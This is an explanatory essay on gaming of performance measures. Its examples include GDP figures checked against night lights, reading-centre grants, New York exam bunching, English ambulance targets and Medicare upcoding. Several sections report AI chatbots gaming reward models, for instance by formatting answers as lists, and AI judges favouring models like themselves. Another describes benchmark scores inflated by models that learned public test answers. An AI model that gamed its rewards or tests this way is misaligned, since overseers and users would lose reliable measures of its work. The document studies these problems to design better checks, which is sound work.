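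Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used this to check official figures for gross domestic product (GDP). According to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, he covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and used Freedom House ratings to separate democracies from autocracies. He asked whether the same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies, rather than estimating growth directly from the lights.

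The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reported from an early draft that 10 per cent more light went with 2.4 per cent more GDP in the most democratic countries and 2.9 to 3.4 per cent more in the most authoritarian ones. Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP*, also working from the draft, puts annual growth in light at about 5 per cent in both free and unfree countries, but annual growth in reported GDP at 3.57 per cent in free countries and 4.46 per cent in unfree ones.

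In the published version, Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35 per cent, so that true growth of 2 per cent is reported as 2.7 per cent. Over 21 years, an economy expands by 52 per cent if it grows at 2 per cent a year, and by 75 per cent if it grows at 2.7 per cent. Martinez also said in an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy (2022) that democracies made up only five of the 20 fastest-growing economies on the official figures, but ten after his adjustment.

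The gap could have an innocent explanation if, for example, autocracies build more factories that work by day and so produce more GDP for each extra bit of light. The draft *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017) reports that differences in economic structure, urbanisation, electrification and statistical capacity do not explain the gap. No list of such factors can be complete, though, and where and when the gap appears is better evidence.

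Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy that autocracies' exaggeration of GDP growth is concentrated in public investment and government consumption, which no outsider verifies. He did not find it in areas like international trade, where other countries record the same shipments. According to his draft paper, the exaggeration is also larger in years of low growth and before elections. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that it is smaller in autocracies with an elected legislature, a central bank that controls monetary policy or a constitutional court.

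The most telling evidence involves foreign aid. Poor countries can lose their eligibility for aid if they look too rich, which gives their governments a reason not to exaggerate. Martinez told VOA (2022), an American state-funded broadcaster, that the pattern appears only once countries have become ineligible. If the pattern came from a real difference in how autocracies use light, that difference would have to begin at about the time aid stops and have no effect on the trade figures, so exaggeration is a much more plausible explanation.

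Critics have found weaknesses in the lights data. *Convergence of Economic Growth and the Great Recession* (2016), which predates Martinez's work, found that growth estimates from lights can be plausible but misleading, because they depend strongly on which countries and years a researcher includes. *ReGNL* (2022), which predicts GDP from lights, cites earlier work showing that the link between lights and GDP varies significantly by region. Researchers who let the link differ by country have found markedly less manipulation.

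*Lost in Translation?* (Gibson, Alimi and Boe-Gibson, 2025) criticises economists for relying on the older American military satellites, which Martinez also used. These satellites blur light over an area of about 25 square kilometres, compared with about half a square kilometre for their successors. The blurring matters most for comparisons between neighbouring districts. It should matter less for national totals, although it isn't the only source of error in the older data.

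Lights are therefore a poor guide to any one country's growth in a given year, and a better guide to a difference between large groups of countries over two decades. Claims about single countries need more caution. VOA reports that, by Martinez's model, China may have overstated its growth by a third over 20 years. It also reports a 2019 Brookings estimate that China had overstated growth by about 2 per cent a year, which would mean the economy was 12 per cent smaller than in the official figures. China denies manipulating its data. Both estimates suggest that China overstated its growth, but neither is precise enough to show by how much.

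A cross-check can also lose its independence through the way it is calibrated. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) used China's national GDP to estimate how much output corresponds to a given amount of light measured by satellite, and then predicted GDP for each local area. Reported local GDP averaged about 2.3 percentage points above the prediction between 2011 and 2019. The study acknowledges that this gap understates the local exaggeration if national GDP is also too high. The satellite data are still independent of local officials, but the prediction depends partly on a number that the national government may have inflated.

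Lights have worked well partly because they are an audit measure, a cross-check with no reward attached. Money and Banking suggests that countries might improve their reporting if observers were willing to apply a "satellite correction" to official figures. That could happen, but if a country's credit rating came to depend on its brightness, its government would also have a reason to raise the reading by leaving street lamps on.

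### Reward models that make the same mistakes

Chatbot developers have tried to get cheaper cross-checks by training extra copies of the reward model they already use to predict people's ratings.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues trained several reward models on the same data from different random starting points. They scored each answer by its lowest rating, or marked it down when the models disagreed. Using these scores to pick the best of many answers almost eliminated overoptimisation and improved performance by up to 70 per cent. The experiment simulated human judgement with a larger reward model, so it couldn't reveal mistakes that the larger model also made.

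Eisenstein and colleagues tested the idea further in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Groups of reward models did better than single ones, especially when the models differed from the start of training, on general text, rather than only in the final stage, when they learned to predict ratings. But gaming continued, because all the models in a group sometimes overrated the same thing. For instance, chatbots trained to be helpful learned to write their answers as lists.

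The model of gaming routes predicts this. A random starting point gives each copy some mistakes of its own, which can be found by comparing it with the other copies. But if the people who supplied the ratings favored lists too much, every copy learns to overrate lists, and adding lists raises all the ratings.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies.

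*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. It also found that models marking other models' work tended to favour those that resembled themselves. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in both studies, so the exact figures are out of date. The problem may well remain, though, since both studies found it was worse among more capable models.

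Adding markers helps less when they share errors, and a standard formula shows by how much. If K markers are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, averaging their marks is as accurate as averaging those of K/(1 + (K−1)r) independent markers. With r at 0.5, four markers are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and a hundred to just under two. A funder that already uses three chatbots to mark children's written answers would therefore gain little from a fourth, and would probably learn more by paying a teacher to mark a sample.

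### Listing the routes and testing a cross-check

The funder can apply this with a table that has a row for each gaming route and a column for each measure. It should fill in the rows by asking people who know how centres cheat and then, for each route, add up the weights of the measures it would raise.

| Gaming route | Written test | Reading to a visitor | Teachers' ratings | School tests | Total weight |
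|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling the format of the written test | Yes | | | | 1/4 |
| Correcting the answer sheets | Yes | | | | 1/4 |
| Finding out the visitor's page in advance | | Yes | | | 1/4 |
| Asking friendly teachers for high ratings | | | Yes | | 1/4 |
| Dropping weak readers before the measurements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |

In the model, the distortion from a route is proportional to the square of its total weight, multiplied by how easy the route is to use. If all five are equally easy, dropping weak readers causes 16 times as much distortion as any other route. Even if it were ten times as hard as the others, it would still cause the most distortion.

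Informativeness is 0.50 when all five routes are open, equally easy to use and dependent on unrelated abilities. Adding a fifth measure that also rises when weak readers leave would not improve it. But the funder could list children when they join and count every child on the list, including those who leave. This closes the last route and raises informativeness to 0.985. Centres might then start turning away weak readers who apply, so the list should include all applicants if possible.

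A blank cell in the table is only a guess that the route doesn't affect the measure, and the funder can test it. With the parents' consent, one centre could spend a week drilling 30 children in the format of the written test, while 30 similar children have ordinary lessons. Reading doesn't improve much in a week, so if the drilled children also do noticeably better with the visitor, the two measures probably share a route, and the visitor should ask for something else. The funder would leave the results out of the centre's score.

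A larger trial could show how centres behave when they choose their own methods. For one term, the funder could offer a random half of the centres a bonus based only on the written test. If their written scores rise compared with the other half but their reading-aloud scores don't, the gain probably comes from gaming, or is at least too narrow to be worth much, and the visitor's check has detected it. If both scores rise, either the children read better or the centres found a trick that raises both. To find out which, the funder would need to send experienced teachers to read with some of the children.

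The cross-check also has to track how well children read. The number of letters in a child's name is impossible to fake, but it is unrelated to reading ability. The funder should compare any candidate with the experienced teachers' judgements before relying on it, though the match needn't be close. If a check has an error of one standard deviation for a single centre, and the errors are unrelated between centres, the average for 50 centres has an error of 0.14 standard deviations. A visitor who hears three children read at each centre can't rank the centres, but can show whether a rise in written scores across all 50 was real.

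## Setting weights, audits and consequences

The funder now has four measures of each centre and must decide how much each centre's grant should depend on each measure, and what to do when the measures disagree. With a single measure, the best choice is to rely on the score less than the data seem to justify.

### How heavily to weight one measure

Suppose the funder wants each centre's grant to match its natural level, and judges a weight by the average squared gap between the two. Take the earlier model, x = η + s·m·β·γ, with stakes and manipulability both at 1. Natural level and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. The funder can allow for the average amount of gaming in the fixed part of the grant, so only differences between centres matter. The rest of the grant is β(η + βγ), which misses the natural level by β²γ − (1 − β)η. The average squared error is therefore

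(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first part is the error from responding too little to real differences between centres. The second is the error from paying for gaming. This second error rises steeply with the weight, because a heavier weight leads centres to fake more points and also pays them more for each one.

| How the funder sets the weight | Weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 0 | 1.00 |
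| Trusts the score as it was before anyone gamed it | 1 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimates until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.318 |
| Picks the best weight and keeps to it | 0.59 | 0.289 |

If the funder studied the scores before tying money to them, it would find that they matched natural levels exactly and would choose a weight of 1. Once the centres responded, its grants would be no more accurate than if it had given every centre the same amount.

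A careful funder would notice this and re-estimate the weight. It could examine a sample of centres closely and find the weight that best fits the scores it now receives. When centres respond to a weight of β, the best-fitting weight is 1/(1 + β²). Starting from a weight of 1, the first re-estimate is 0.5. Centres then game less, so the next estimate is 0.8, followed by 0.61 and 0.73. The weight eventually settles at 0.68, where it best fits the scores that centres produce in response to it.

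Frankel and Kartik prove that the funder can do better by setting the weight below this point. At 0.68 the weight fits the scores as well as possible, so a small cut barely worsens the fit but does reduce gaming. Cutting the weight from 0.68 to 0.65 adds 0.004 to the error by worsening the fit and removes 0.021 by making the scores more informative. The error is lowest at a weight of 0.59.

The funder doesn't need to find this number exactly, since any weight from 0.5 to 0.68 keeps the error within 10 per cent of the lowest possible. Avoiding a weight of 1 matters much more. If the stakes double, re-estimation settles at a weight of 0.50, while the best weight is 0.42. As long as natural level and gaming ability are unrelated, the best weight is never more than about 21 per cent below the weight re-estimation reaches.

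The advice can reverse if the user also values the ability to game the measure, as a university may value the ability to prepare for exams. In this example, that happens if gaming ability makes up more than 38 per cent of what the user wants its decisions to reflect. Frankel and Kartik add that a user who values hard work for its own sake has a reason to raise the weight, while one who cares about the time people waste on gaming has a reason to lower it further.

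### Keeping to the weight

Once the centres have responded to a weight of 0.59, the best-fitting weight is 0.74, so the funder is trusting their scores too little. Switching to 0.74 after the scores are in would cut that year's error from 0.289 to 0.258, and an analyst who looked only at the data would recommend the change.

But the centres will then expect the funder to do this every year. If the weight ends up at 0.68, the error rises to 0.318, and by the second year after the switch the funder has lost more than it gained. A funder that is closing the programme next month doesn't have this reason to avoid the switch, and the centres may guess that.

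Competition also makes it harder to reduce gaming by giving a measure less weight. Frankel and Kartik note that a single college has little influence on how hard applicants cram for a test that many colleges use. If it gives the test less weight than the data justify, applicants will cram as before and the college will choose worse students. A dominant search engine has more influence because website owners tailor their pages specifically to its rules. Colleges might need a government rule or an agreement among themselves to lower the weight.

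The funder could make its promise more believable by writing the weight into the grant contract before the year begins, so that a centre could challenge a later change. It could also have an outside body calculate the grants. Keeping the low weight secret would defeat its purpose, because centres decide how much to fake based on the weight they expect.

### Weights across several measures

When a funder uses several measures, it should most reduce the weight on those where centres differ most in their ability to game them. This may mean giving other measures more weight than the data justify. Ball derives this result for an outside body that combines several measures into one score, as FICO does for American borrowers.

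Suppose the written test has little ordinary error, with a variance of 0.25, but gaming ability on it varies between centres with a standard deviation of 4. The visitor's assessment has more ordinary error, with a variance of 1, but no centre can game it. Natural levels still have a variance of 1. Ball's equations then give these results:

| How the user of the measures decides | Weight on visitor | Weight on test | Error |
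|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the weights that fitted before anyone gamed | 0.17 | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| Sees both measures and re-estimates | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.367 |
| Sees only a summary score | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.356 |
| Sees both and keeps to the best weights | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.354 |

The summary score does better than full disclosure because it stops the user from reacting to the parts. Given how much centres game under the summary score, a user who could see both measures would want weights of 0.34 on the visitor and 0.32 on the test. Centres would anticipate this and game the test harder, which would push the error back up to 0.367. A user who sees only the total can't tell where the points came from, and does best to accept it as given.

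When the ordinary errors in different measures are unrelated, Ball ranks which measures to favour by the cube of the standard deviation of each measure's ordinary error, divided by the standard deviation of gaming ability. The lower this ratio, the further the measure's weight should fall below the one that would best fit the resulting data. An accurate measure gets a heavy weight, so centres game it heavily and the user gains most by reducing that weight. The score must then give too much weight to at least one other measure, or it would be wrong on average and its user would rescale it.

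Even after these adjustments, an accurate measure may still deserve the heaviest weight, just less than its accuracy would suggest. Frankel and Kartik suggest that credit scores rely relatively more on the length of someone's credit history, and less on how much of their credit they are using, if the history is harder to manipulate.

Nearly all the benefit in the table comes from taking gaming into account at all, and hiding the parts reduces the error by only another 3 per cent. In one of Ball's own examples, with two equally accurate measures and twice the spread in gaming ability on one of them, the reduction is under 0.2 per cent. A summary also makes it harder for parents to see what a centre does badly, and a centre with an excellent written result will want to show it to the funder anyway. So the funder should probably publish the parts, unless it has reason to think it would gain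 much more by hiding them.

### Four rules for combining measures

If the measures are averaged, a centre can make up for a poor result on one with a good result on another. It can also do all its faking on the measure where faking is cheapest. Suppose Harbour Road has a real level of 55 on all four measures and wants to appear to be at 65. Each faked point costs it £100 on the written test, £200 on teachers' ratings, £300 on the school tests and £400 with the visitor.

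| Rule | What Harbour Road must do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Take the average | Add 40 points to the written test | £4,000 |
| Take the lowest | Add 10 points to all four measures | £10,000 |
| Require a pass on every measure | Add 10 points to all four measures | £10,000 |
| Take the average, but investigate if the measures disagree | Add 10 points to all four measures to avoid standing out | £10,000 |

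Basing a centre's grant on its lowest result is similar to requiring it to pass every measure, but the two rules differ in how far they encourage faking. If the grant rises with the lowest result, the centre may always find it worthwhile to fake another point on every measure. Under a pass mark, it gains nothing from scoring above the mark.

None of these rules helps against gaming that raises every measure at once. If dropping weak readers costs Harbour Road £350 for each point it adds to all four measures, the school can beat any of the rules for £3,500.

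The strict rules also fail many honest centres. Suppose an honest centre has a true level of 65, the pass mark is 60, and each measure has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5. The centre has an 84 per cent chance of passing any one measure, but only a 50 per cent chance of passing all four. If the funder averages the four measures, the errors partly cancel and the centre has a 98 per cent chance of passing.

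Lowering the pass mark to about 52 would let this centre pass all four measures 98 per cent of the time. But a centre with a real level of 55 that faked nothing would then pass 24 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent when the measures are averaged. The rule that makes faking harder is therefore worse at distinguishing between centres with different real levels when none of them fake.

Investigating disagreements mostly avoids this problem. The funder can base the grant on the average and visit any centre whose highest and lowest results differ by more than 18 points. About 5 per cent of honest centres will exceed that gap by chance, but each will lose a morning to the visit rather than its grant. If Harbour Road fakes only the written test, its gap will be around 40 points and the funder will almost certainly visit. It could probably add 8 points to the written test unnoticed, but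 this would raise its average by only 2 points.

### What to do when measures disagree

The funder shouldn't punish a centre for a gap alone. Suppose 10 of the 100 centres fake heavily and the rule flags 8 of them. It will also flag 4 or 5 of the 90 honest centres, so more than a third of the flagged centres will be innocent. A flag is weaker evidence when cheating is rarer. If only 2 centres fake and the rule catches the same share of them, about three quarters of the flagged centres will be innocent.

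A second test under supervision is a good way to tell cheating from real gains. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) developed a method for detecting teachers who cheat by looking for classrooms with both unexpected changes in test scores and suspicious patterns of answers. When pupils took another test under close supervision, scores in the classrooms flagged as likely cheats fell by more than a full grade equivalent (a year's normal progress), according to *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, a summary by NBER, the American research bureau that published the study.

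Scores would probably have fallen somewhat even without cheating, because a search for unusual jumps also picks out lucky classes. But luck seems unlikely to account for a whole year's progress, especially when the answers also looked suspicious. An average fall still doesn't prove that every flagged teacher cheated, so the retest lets the funder judge each classroom or centre by a result that staff had little chance to alter.

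*trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, a blog post about Goodhart's law, also favours using overlapping measures to trigger close investigation rather than "high stakes" action, but only as a second choice to having managers specify the output they want and the resources available, then trust people to get on with it. That is good advice for a manager who can see the output, but the funder here can't.

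### How many visits, and whom to warn

Suppose faking is worth £4,000 to a centre, a visit always uncovers it, and a centre that is caught loses £20,000. A centre that cares only about money will stop faking if its chance of a visit is above 20 per cent. If the funder can afford ten visits and spreads them at random over 100 centres, the expected penalty for faking is only £2,000, which is less than the £4,000 gain, so the visits deter nobody.

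The funder could instead announce a pool of 49 centres and draw the ten visits from it. Each centre in the pool has a 20.4 per cent chance of a visit and an expected loss from faking of about £4,080, so it has no reason to fake. The other 51 know they will not be visited this year, so the funder should draw a new pool each time and always include centres whose measures disagree. Doubling the penalty would let ten visits deter almost any of the 100 centres from faking, but it would double the harm to a centre that an investigator wrongly found guilty.

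The same reasoning applies to the contents of a test. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares pupils choosing what to study with drivers choosing where to slow down. He concludes that incentives need to be concentrated for people who find the desired action burdensome. Pupils who find learning hard therefore need to be told exactly what the test will require.

Suppose a course has ten topics, the test covers two, and a pupil gains £100 for each tested topic they know. If the pupil doesn't know which two will come up, learning a topic is worth £20 on average. If the pupil does know, each of the two is worth £100 and the other eight are worth nothing.

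| Cost of learning a topic | Topics learned if the test is a surprise | Topics learned if the contents are announced |
|---|---|---|
| £10 | 10 | 2 |
| £50 | 0 | 2 |

A surprise test is therefore better for the pupil who learns easily and worse for the one who struggles. The example exaggerates the contrast by leaving out curiosity, pride and help from teachers. But a funder that wants centres to teach every part of reading should worry that its weakest centres may give up if they can't tell what it expects.

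### Work that no measure covers

A centre may neglect work that the funder doesn't measure, as in the earlier example of reading speed and understanding. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) explain in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* that when two tasks compete for the same effort, a stronger reward for one typically draws effort away from the other. To get people to work on something hard to measure, an employer may need to keep rewards weak for everything, including work that is easy to measure.

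Suppose a centre's staff spend 20 hours a week on reading speed, which is tested, and 20 hours on stories, which aren't measured. The funder offers a bonus for speed. Each £1 of bonus gets the staff to work an extra half hour on speed and to move one hour from stories to speed. At £5, they spend 27.5 hours on speed and 15 on stories. The bonus helps the children only if the 7.5 extra hours on speed are worth more to them than the 5 lost hours of stories.

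This would be a reason for a low weight even if nobody could fake the test. The best weight of 0.59 in the first example doesn't account for it, so the funder should set a lower weight if it thinks important work is going unmeasured.

Measuring the stories as well may not solve the problem if centres know more than the funder about which work they find easy. Suppose a point on stories takes some centres twice as much effort as a point on speed, while for others the reverse is true. The funder can get the first kind of centre to do both by paying twice as much per point for stories, and the second kind by paying twice as much per point for speed. But if it offers both contracts and lets the centres choose, each will pick the one that pays double for the work it finds easier, and do only that work.

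Ederer and colleagues prove that no choice of openly announced contracts can get both kinds of centre to work on both tasks when each contract pays a fixed rate per point and effort on one task fully replaces effort on the other. A more complicated contract might work. They describe a 2001 model by MacDonald and Marx in which the more the employer needs both tasks done, the more the best scheme rewards success on both together. Taking the lowest of several measures has a similar effect.

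### Random weights

Ederer and colleagues study a simpler remedy, setting the weights at random. The funder announces two formulas, one paying mainly for speed and the other mainly for stories, and tosses a coin to choose between them. The centres know both formulas and the odds, but must decide how to teach before they learn the result.

Suppose one formula pays £20 per point for speed and nothing for stories, and the other does the opposite. A centre that earns 10 points on speed alone gets either £200 or nothing, while one that earns 5 points on each gets £100 whichever formula the coin toss selects. A centre that dislikes risk therefore has a reason to work on both, even if it finds one somewhat easier.

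The drawback is that the centres have to bear more risk, and the funder may have to pay them more to accept it. Ederer and colleagues find that some announced contract is better than the coin toss in any of these cases:

- the centres have no private knowledge about which task they find easier;
- they don't dislike risk enough for the coin toss to make them do both;
- the funder doesn't value a balance between the tasks enough.

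The coin toss works better when centres have only a slight private preference between tasks. It also works better when centres strongly dislike risk and the measures have little error, or when the errors in the two measures are so small or so alike that splitting the reward between them would hardly reduce the risk.

Ball reaches a compatible result for scores that predict quality. If the people being scored don't mind risk, they respond only to the average weight, so random weights add error without reducing gaming. A small reading centre that depends on each new grant probably minds risk a great deal, so it would respond to random weights, but it could also least afford a bad result. The funder should therefore use random weights only for a modest part of the grant, if at all.

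### What the centres should know

People have long proposed surprise as a defence against gaming. Ederer and colleagues trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every part of a subject if they couldn't know which part the examiners would choose. Bevan and Hood, who studied the gaming of English hospital targets, also recommended that the government make its hospital assessments more random, at the expense of transparency.

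The U.S. News rankings of American law schools show why it is tempting to keep weights secret. After the magazine published its weights, some schools cut full-time enrollment to raise their typical admission score, and some created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures. U.S. News later indicated that it would stop being "totally transparent" about its methods.

But centres have a strong claim to know the rule. Without knowing it, a centre that loses its grant can't check for a clerical error, argue that the funder treated it unfairly, or work out what to improve. Secrecy also makes it easier for the funder to hide mistakes or favouritism, and it may not make the scores more accurate. Ball notes that secrecy could help if it reduced everyone's return from gaming equally, but could do harm if people formed different beliefs about the rule and so gamed it by different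 amounts. The good results from secrecy in Kenya covered only a week at a time.

Most of the methods in this section don't need a secret rule. The committed weight works only if centres know and believe it. Ball's summary score hides the parts from the person making the decision, but the people being scored can know the whole formula. For Bentham's exam, the coin toss and the random visits, only the outcome of the draw has to stay hidden until people have done their work. The funder can publish the measures, the weights, the chance of a visit and the penalties in advance, and reveal the test page and the results of the draws afterwards.

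It is harder to decide whether to publish the size of the gap that triggers an investigation, because publishing it would show centres how much they can fake without being investigated. I think the funder could reasonably keep the number secret, provided that an outside auditor holds a copy, every centre investigated gets an explanation and a chance to appeal, and no centre loses its grant because of the secret number.

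## Detecting that a measure has stopped working

The funder's measures, weights and visits can still fail as the centres learn how they work. Gaming often leaves traces in data the funder already holds. Each kind of trace can also have an innocent cause, so the funder should check for one before changing anything.

### Too many results just past the line

When people game their results to avoid narrowly missing a threshold, unusually few results fall just below it and unusually many fall just above it. Economists call this pattern bunching.

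In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues measured bunching in New York City's scores on the Regents exams. Pupils must pass these exams in five core subjects to graduate from high school. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the main pass marks were 55 and 65. For most of the study period, teachers marked their own school's papers. In maths and science, they had to re-mark any paper that scored between 60 and 64.

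The researchers took 1.6 million exams from 2004 to 2010 and counted how many got each score. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out scores close to the pass marks, and used it to estimate how many exams would have received those scores without gaming. They then averaged the number of exams missing below each pass mark and the number of extra exams at or just above it.

The funder could do the same if it paid centres for each child who scored at least 60. Suppose the curve predicts 80 children at every score from 57 to 60, but the actual counts are 55, 48, 41 and 180. Then 96 fewer children than predicted scored 57 to 59, and 100 more scored 60. About two in five of the 240 children who should have just failed seem to have had help. Chance would rarely change the number scoring 57 to 59 by more than about 30.

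New York's figures were similar. Dee and colleagues estimate that teachers inflated the scores on about 6 per cent of all core exams and 44 per cent of those close enough to a pass mark for a few extra points to matter.

Some spikes in exam results are harmless. On a science exam in June 2004, 1,820 pupils scored 77, about twice as many as scored 76 or 78, because two different raw marks both converted to 77. The researchers corrected for this, and they counted only first attempts because pupils who resit until they pass can also cause bunching. Pupils couldn't have aimed for exactly 65, because only the markers had the charts for converting raw marks into scores.

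The results are evidence against a more serious possibility, that teachers were correcting honest mistakes when they re-marked borderline papers. Honest corrections would lower some scores as well as raise others, and would put some papers well above the threshold. In maths and science, almost all the extra papers scored exactly 55 or 65, and there was no bunching just below 50. The city's younger pupils also took tests with important thresholds, but the state marked those centrally, and their results showed no bunching.

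The strongest evidence came when New York changed how exams were marked. In February 2011 the Wall Street Journal exposed the pattern, and in May the state banned schools from re-marking borderline papers. Some schools sent their papers to central marking sites in 2012, and all did in 2013. The table shows the share of exams near the 65 mark that teachers inflated each June.

| June exams | Schools that joined central marking in 2012 | Other schools |
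|---|---|---|
| 2010, before the changes | 73% | 62% |
| 2011, after the ban on re-marking | 17% | 13% |
| 2012, central marking in the first group only | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013, central marking everywhere | None detectable | None detectable |

Bad publicity may have caused some of the fall in 2011. It is a much less likely explanation for 2012, when inflation vanished in the schools that had joined central marking and barely changed in the others. No school tried central marking without the earlier ban, so it is unclear whether central marking alone would have worked as completely.

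The stakes for schools don't seem to have driven the gaming. Teachers inflated scores on 60 per cent of borderline exams in 2001 and 2002, before the government and the city began judging schools by the results, and on 42 per cent in 2008 to 2010, when both did. In an experiment that offered some schools staff bonuses for better results, teachers inflated 41 per cent of borderline exams at those schools and 44 per cent at the others. Dee and colleagues think teachers mostly wanted to spare pupils the consequences of just failing. A funder that looked only at who gets paid would have missed this motive.

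Bunching reveals only gaming caused by a threshold. If teachers had added three points to every paper, the whole curve would have shifted but stayed smooth. The test also needs many results near the threshold. If a hundred centres are spread over 40 marks, only two or three fall at each mark, so the funder would have to look at individual children's scores.

### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

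English ambulance times are harder to interpret, because the target may have produced real improvement as well as gaming. The government wanted ambulance services to reach 75 per cent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) explains that England included the target in its published star ratings, and that the chief executive of a service with no stars risked losing their job. The other UK countries had the same target without the ratings, and missed it by wide margins.

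Reported performance in England rose sharply. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* gives comparable figures for 17 services. One met the target in the year to March 2000, and 14 met it in the year to March 2005, when the worst service reached 71 per cent.

Ambulance response times clustered around the target. RealKM (2018), a knowledge management site, reports that Bevan and Hood found extensive gaming at the thresholds of targets, and it includes a chart of the response times for readers to guess the target from.

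Real effort can also cause crowding. If managers station ambulances so that more of them arrive in seven minutes instead of nine, more response times will fall under eight minutes. But traffic is unpredictable, so the times should form a broad hump. Far fewer responses at 8 minutes 1 second than at 7 minutes 59 seconds would suggest that somebody altered the records, and an investigator could compare them with automatic logs of phone calls and vehicle positions.

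Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe four situations that look the same to a government that sees only a met target. Applied to ambulances, they are:

- crews reach urgent patients sooner and nothing else suffers;
- crews reach urgent patients sooner because less urgent ones wait longer;
- the service meets the target in a way that defeats its purpose;
- the service misses the target and staff alter the data to hide it.

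Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* gives an example of the third. The clock stopped when the first vehicle arrived, even if it was a motorbike and the patient needed to go to hospital. One in four patients who needed hospital treatment then had a further wait that the figures didn't show. Ambulance staff also recorded whether a call counted as an emergency, so they could have improved the figures by reclassifying slow calls. Neither practice requires recording a false time, so accurate time logs would not rule them out.

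A summary of Bevan's research by LSE, the university where he works, is more favourable. It lists ambulance response times among the measures that are hard to game and can therefore work well with sanctions. That is reasonable where a machine records the time and somebody outside the service classifies the call, but too generous to the system Public Finance describes. Managers whose jobs are at risk have reason to speed up ambulances as well as to adjust figures, so some of the improvement in England was probably real, but the reported times can't show how much.

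Bunching can also happen because people hold back. Bevan and Hood describe how Soviet planners based next year's target on this year's output, so a sensible factory director would beat the plan by 5 per cent but never by 25. If the funder raises each centre's target after a good year, it should expect few centres to beat their targets by much.

### Different responses to the same rule

Even without a threshold, comparing how several organisations respond to the same rule may reveal gaming. In Medicare, the American health programme mainly for people over 65, insurers report their members' diagnoses to the government, which pays them more for sicker members. Some insurers report diagnoses that their members don't have, a practice known as upcoding. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that upcoding costs taxpayers over $12 billion a year, and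 proposes a way to rank insurers by how likely they are to be gaming, so that auditors know which to check first.

An insurer that reports a lot of illness may have sick members rather than be gaming the measure. In an example from the paper, one insurer games heavily but has healthier members than another that games only slightly.

| | Heavy gamer | Light gamer |
|---|---|---|
| Members who have the illness | 5% | 12% |
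| Members reported as having it | 10% | 13.7% |
| Reported rate if both had members with a true rate of 8% | 13% | 9.7% |

An auditor who relied on the reported rates would visit the wrong insurer. The last row, which extends the example, ranks the insurers correctly because it compares what the two would report about the same people. Nobody can observe this directly, so Chang and colleagues estimate it from members' ages, medical histories and other characteristics. They prove that the method can rank insurers by their willingness to game, but it can't show how much any of them games unless the true rate of illness is known.

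The proof requires that all the insurers face the same rewards and the same basic costs of gaming, that they cover some of the same types of members, and that the data include everything relevant about those members. It also attributes every remaining difference between insurers to gaming, so an insurer whose doctors are better at finding real illness would appear to be gaming the measure.

Chang and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated organisations with very different populations. With seven audits, their best version caught on average 86 per cent of the five worst gamers. A standard method that looks for unusual records caught 52 per cent, and picking at random would catch 35 per cent. Auditing the organisations that reported the highest rates did worse than picking at random. When the populations were alike, the new method did no better than the search for unusual records.

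The test on real data is much less convincing. Claims data from private insurers are not widely available, so the researchers used a sample of 37,893 people whose care Medicare paid for directly. They treated each American state as one party and ranked the states by how readily their doctors and hospitals seemed to diagnose diabetes. They compared the ranking with 104 facts about health care in each state. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers, which other researchers suspect of upcoding more.

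But only one of those five was statistically significant, with a correlation of 0.29. With 104 comparisons, chance alone would produce two or three positive correlations that strong. The method also relied on earlier diagnoses to judge how sick people were. If providers had inflated those too, their patients would have looked sicker and the new diagnoses more reasonable, hiding some of the gaming.

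The funder could use the results of similar children elsewhere to predict each reading centre's score from its children's ages, earlier results and home circumstances. A centre that scored far above its prediction could be teaching exceptionally well or cheating, so the funder should visit it.

### Public tests and fresh ones

People who prepare for one test often do worse on an unfamiliar test of the same subject, as happened with school tests in Texas that carried rewards. Tests of AI systems now have an extreme form of this problem. They are also unusually easy to study, because a tester can give the same model as many tests as they like.

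SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model writes code for each problem, and automatic tests check whether it works. The stakes are high because AI companies advertise their scores and customers compare them. Gaming takes almost no effort, since the problems and their solutions are on the internet, where developers gather training text. A model can learn the answers without anybody intending it, and the developer has to work to prevent this.

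A second public test from the same websites would make a poor cross-check because it can be gamed the same way. Problems written after the model finished training are much better. Private problems also work for a while, but a tester who runs a company's model on the company's computers has to send the company the questions.

A model may score lower on fresh problems than on public ones because the fresh problems are harder. One way to check is to give both tests to a model trained before either set of problems existed.

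| | Public test | Fresh test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 80 | 62 | 18 |
| Older model | 40 | 34 | 6 |

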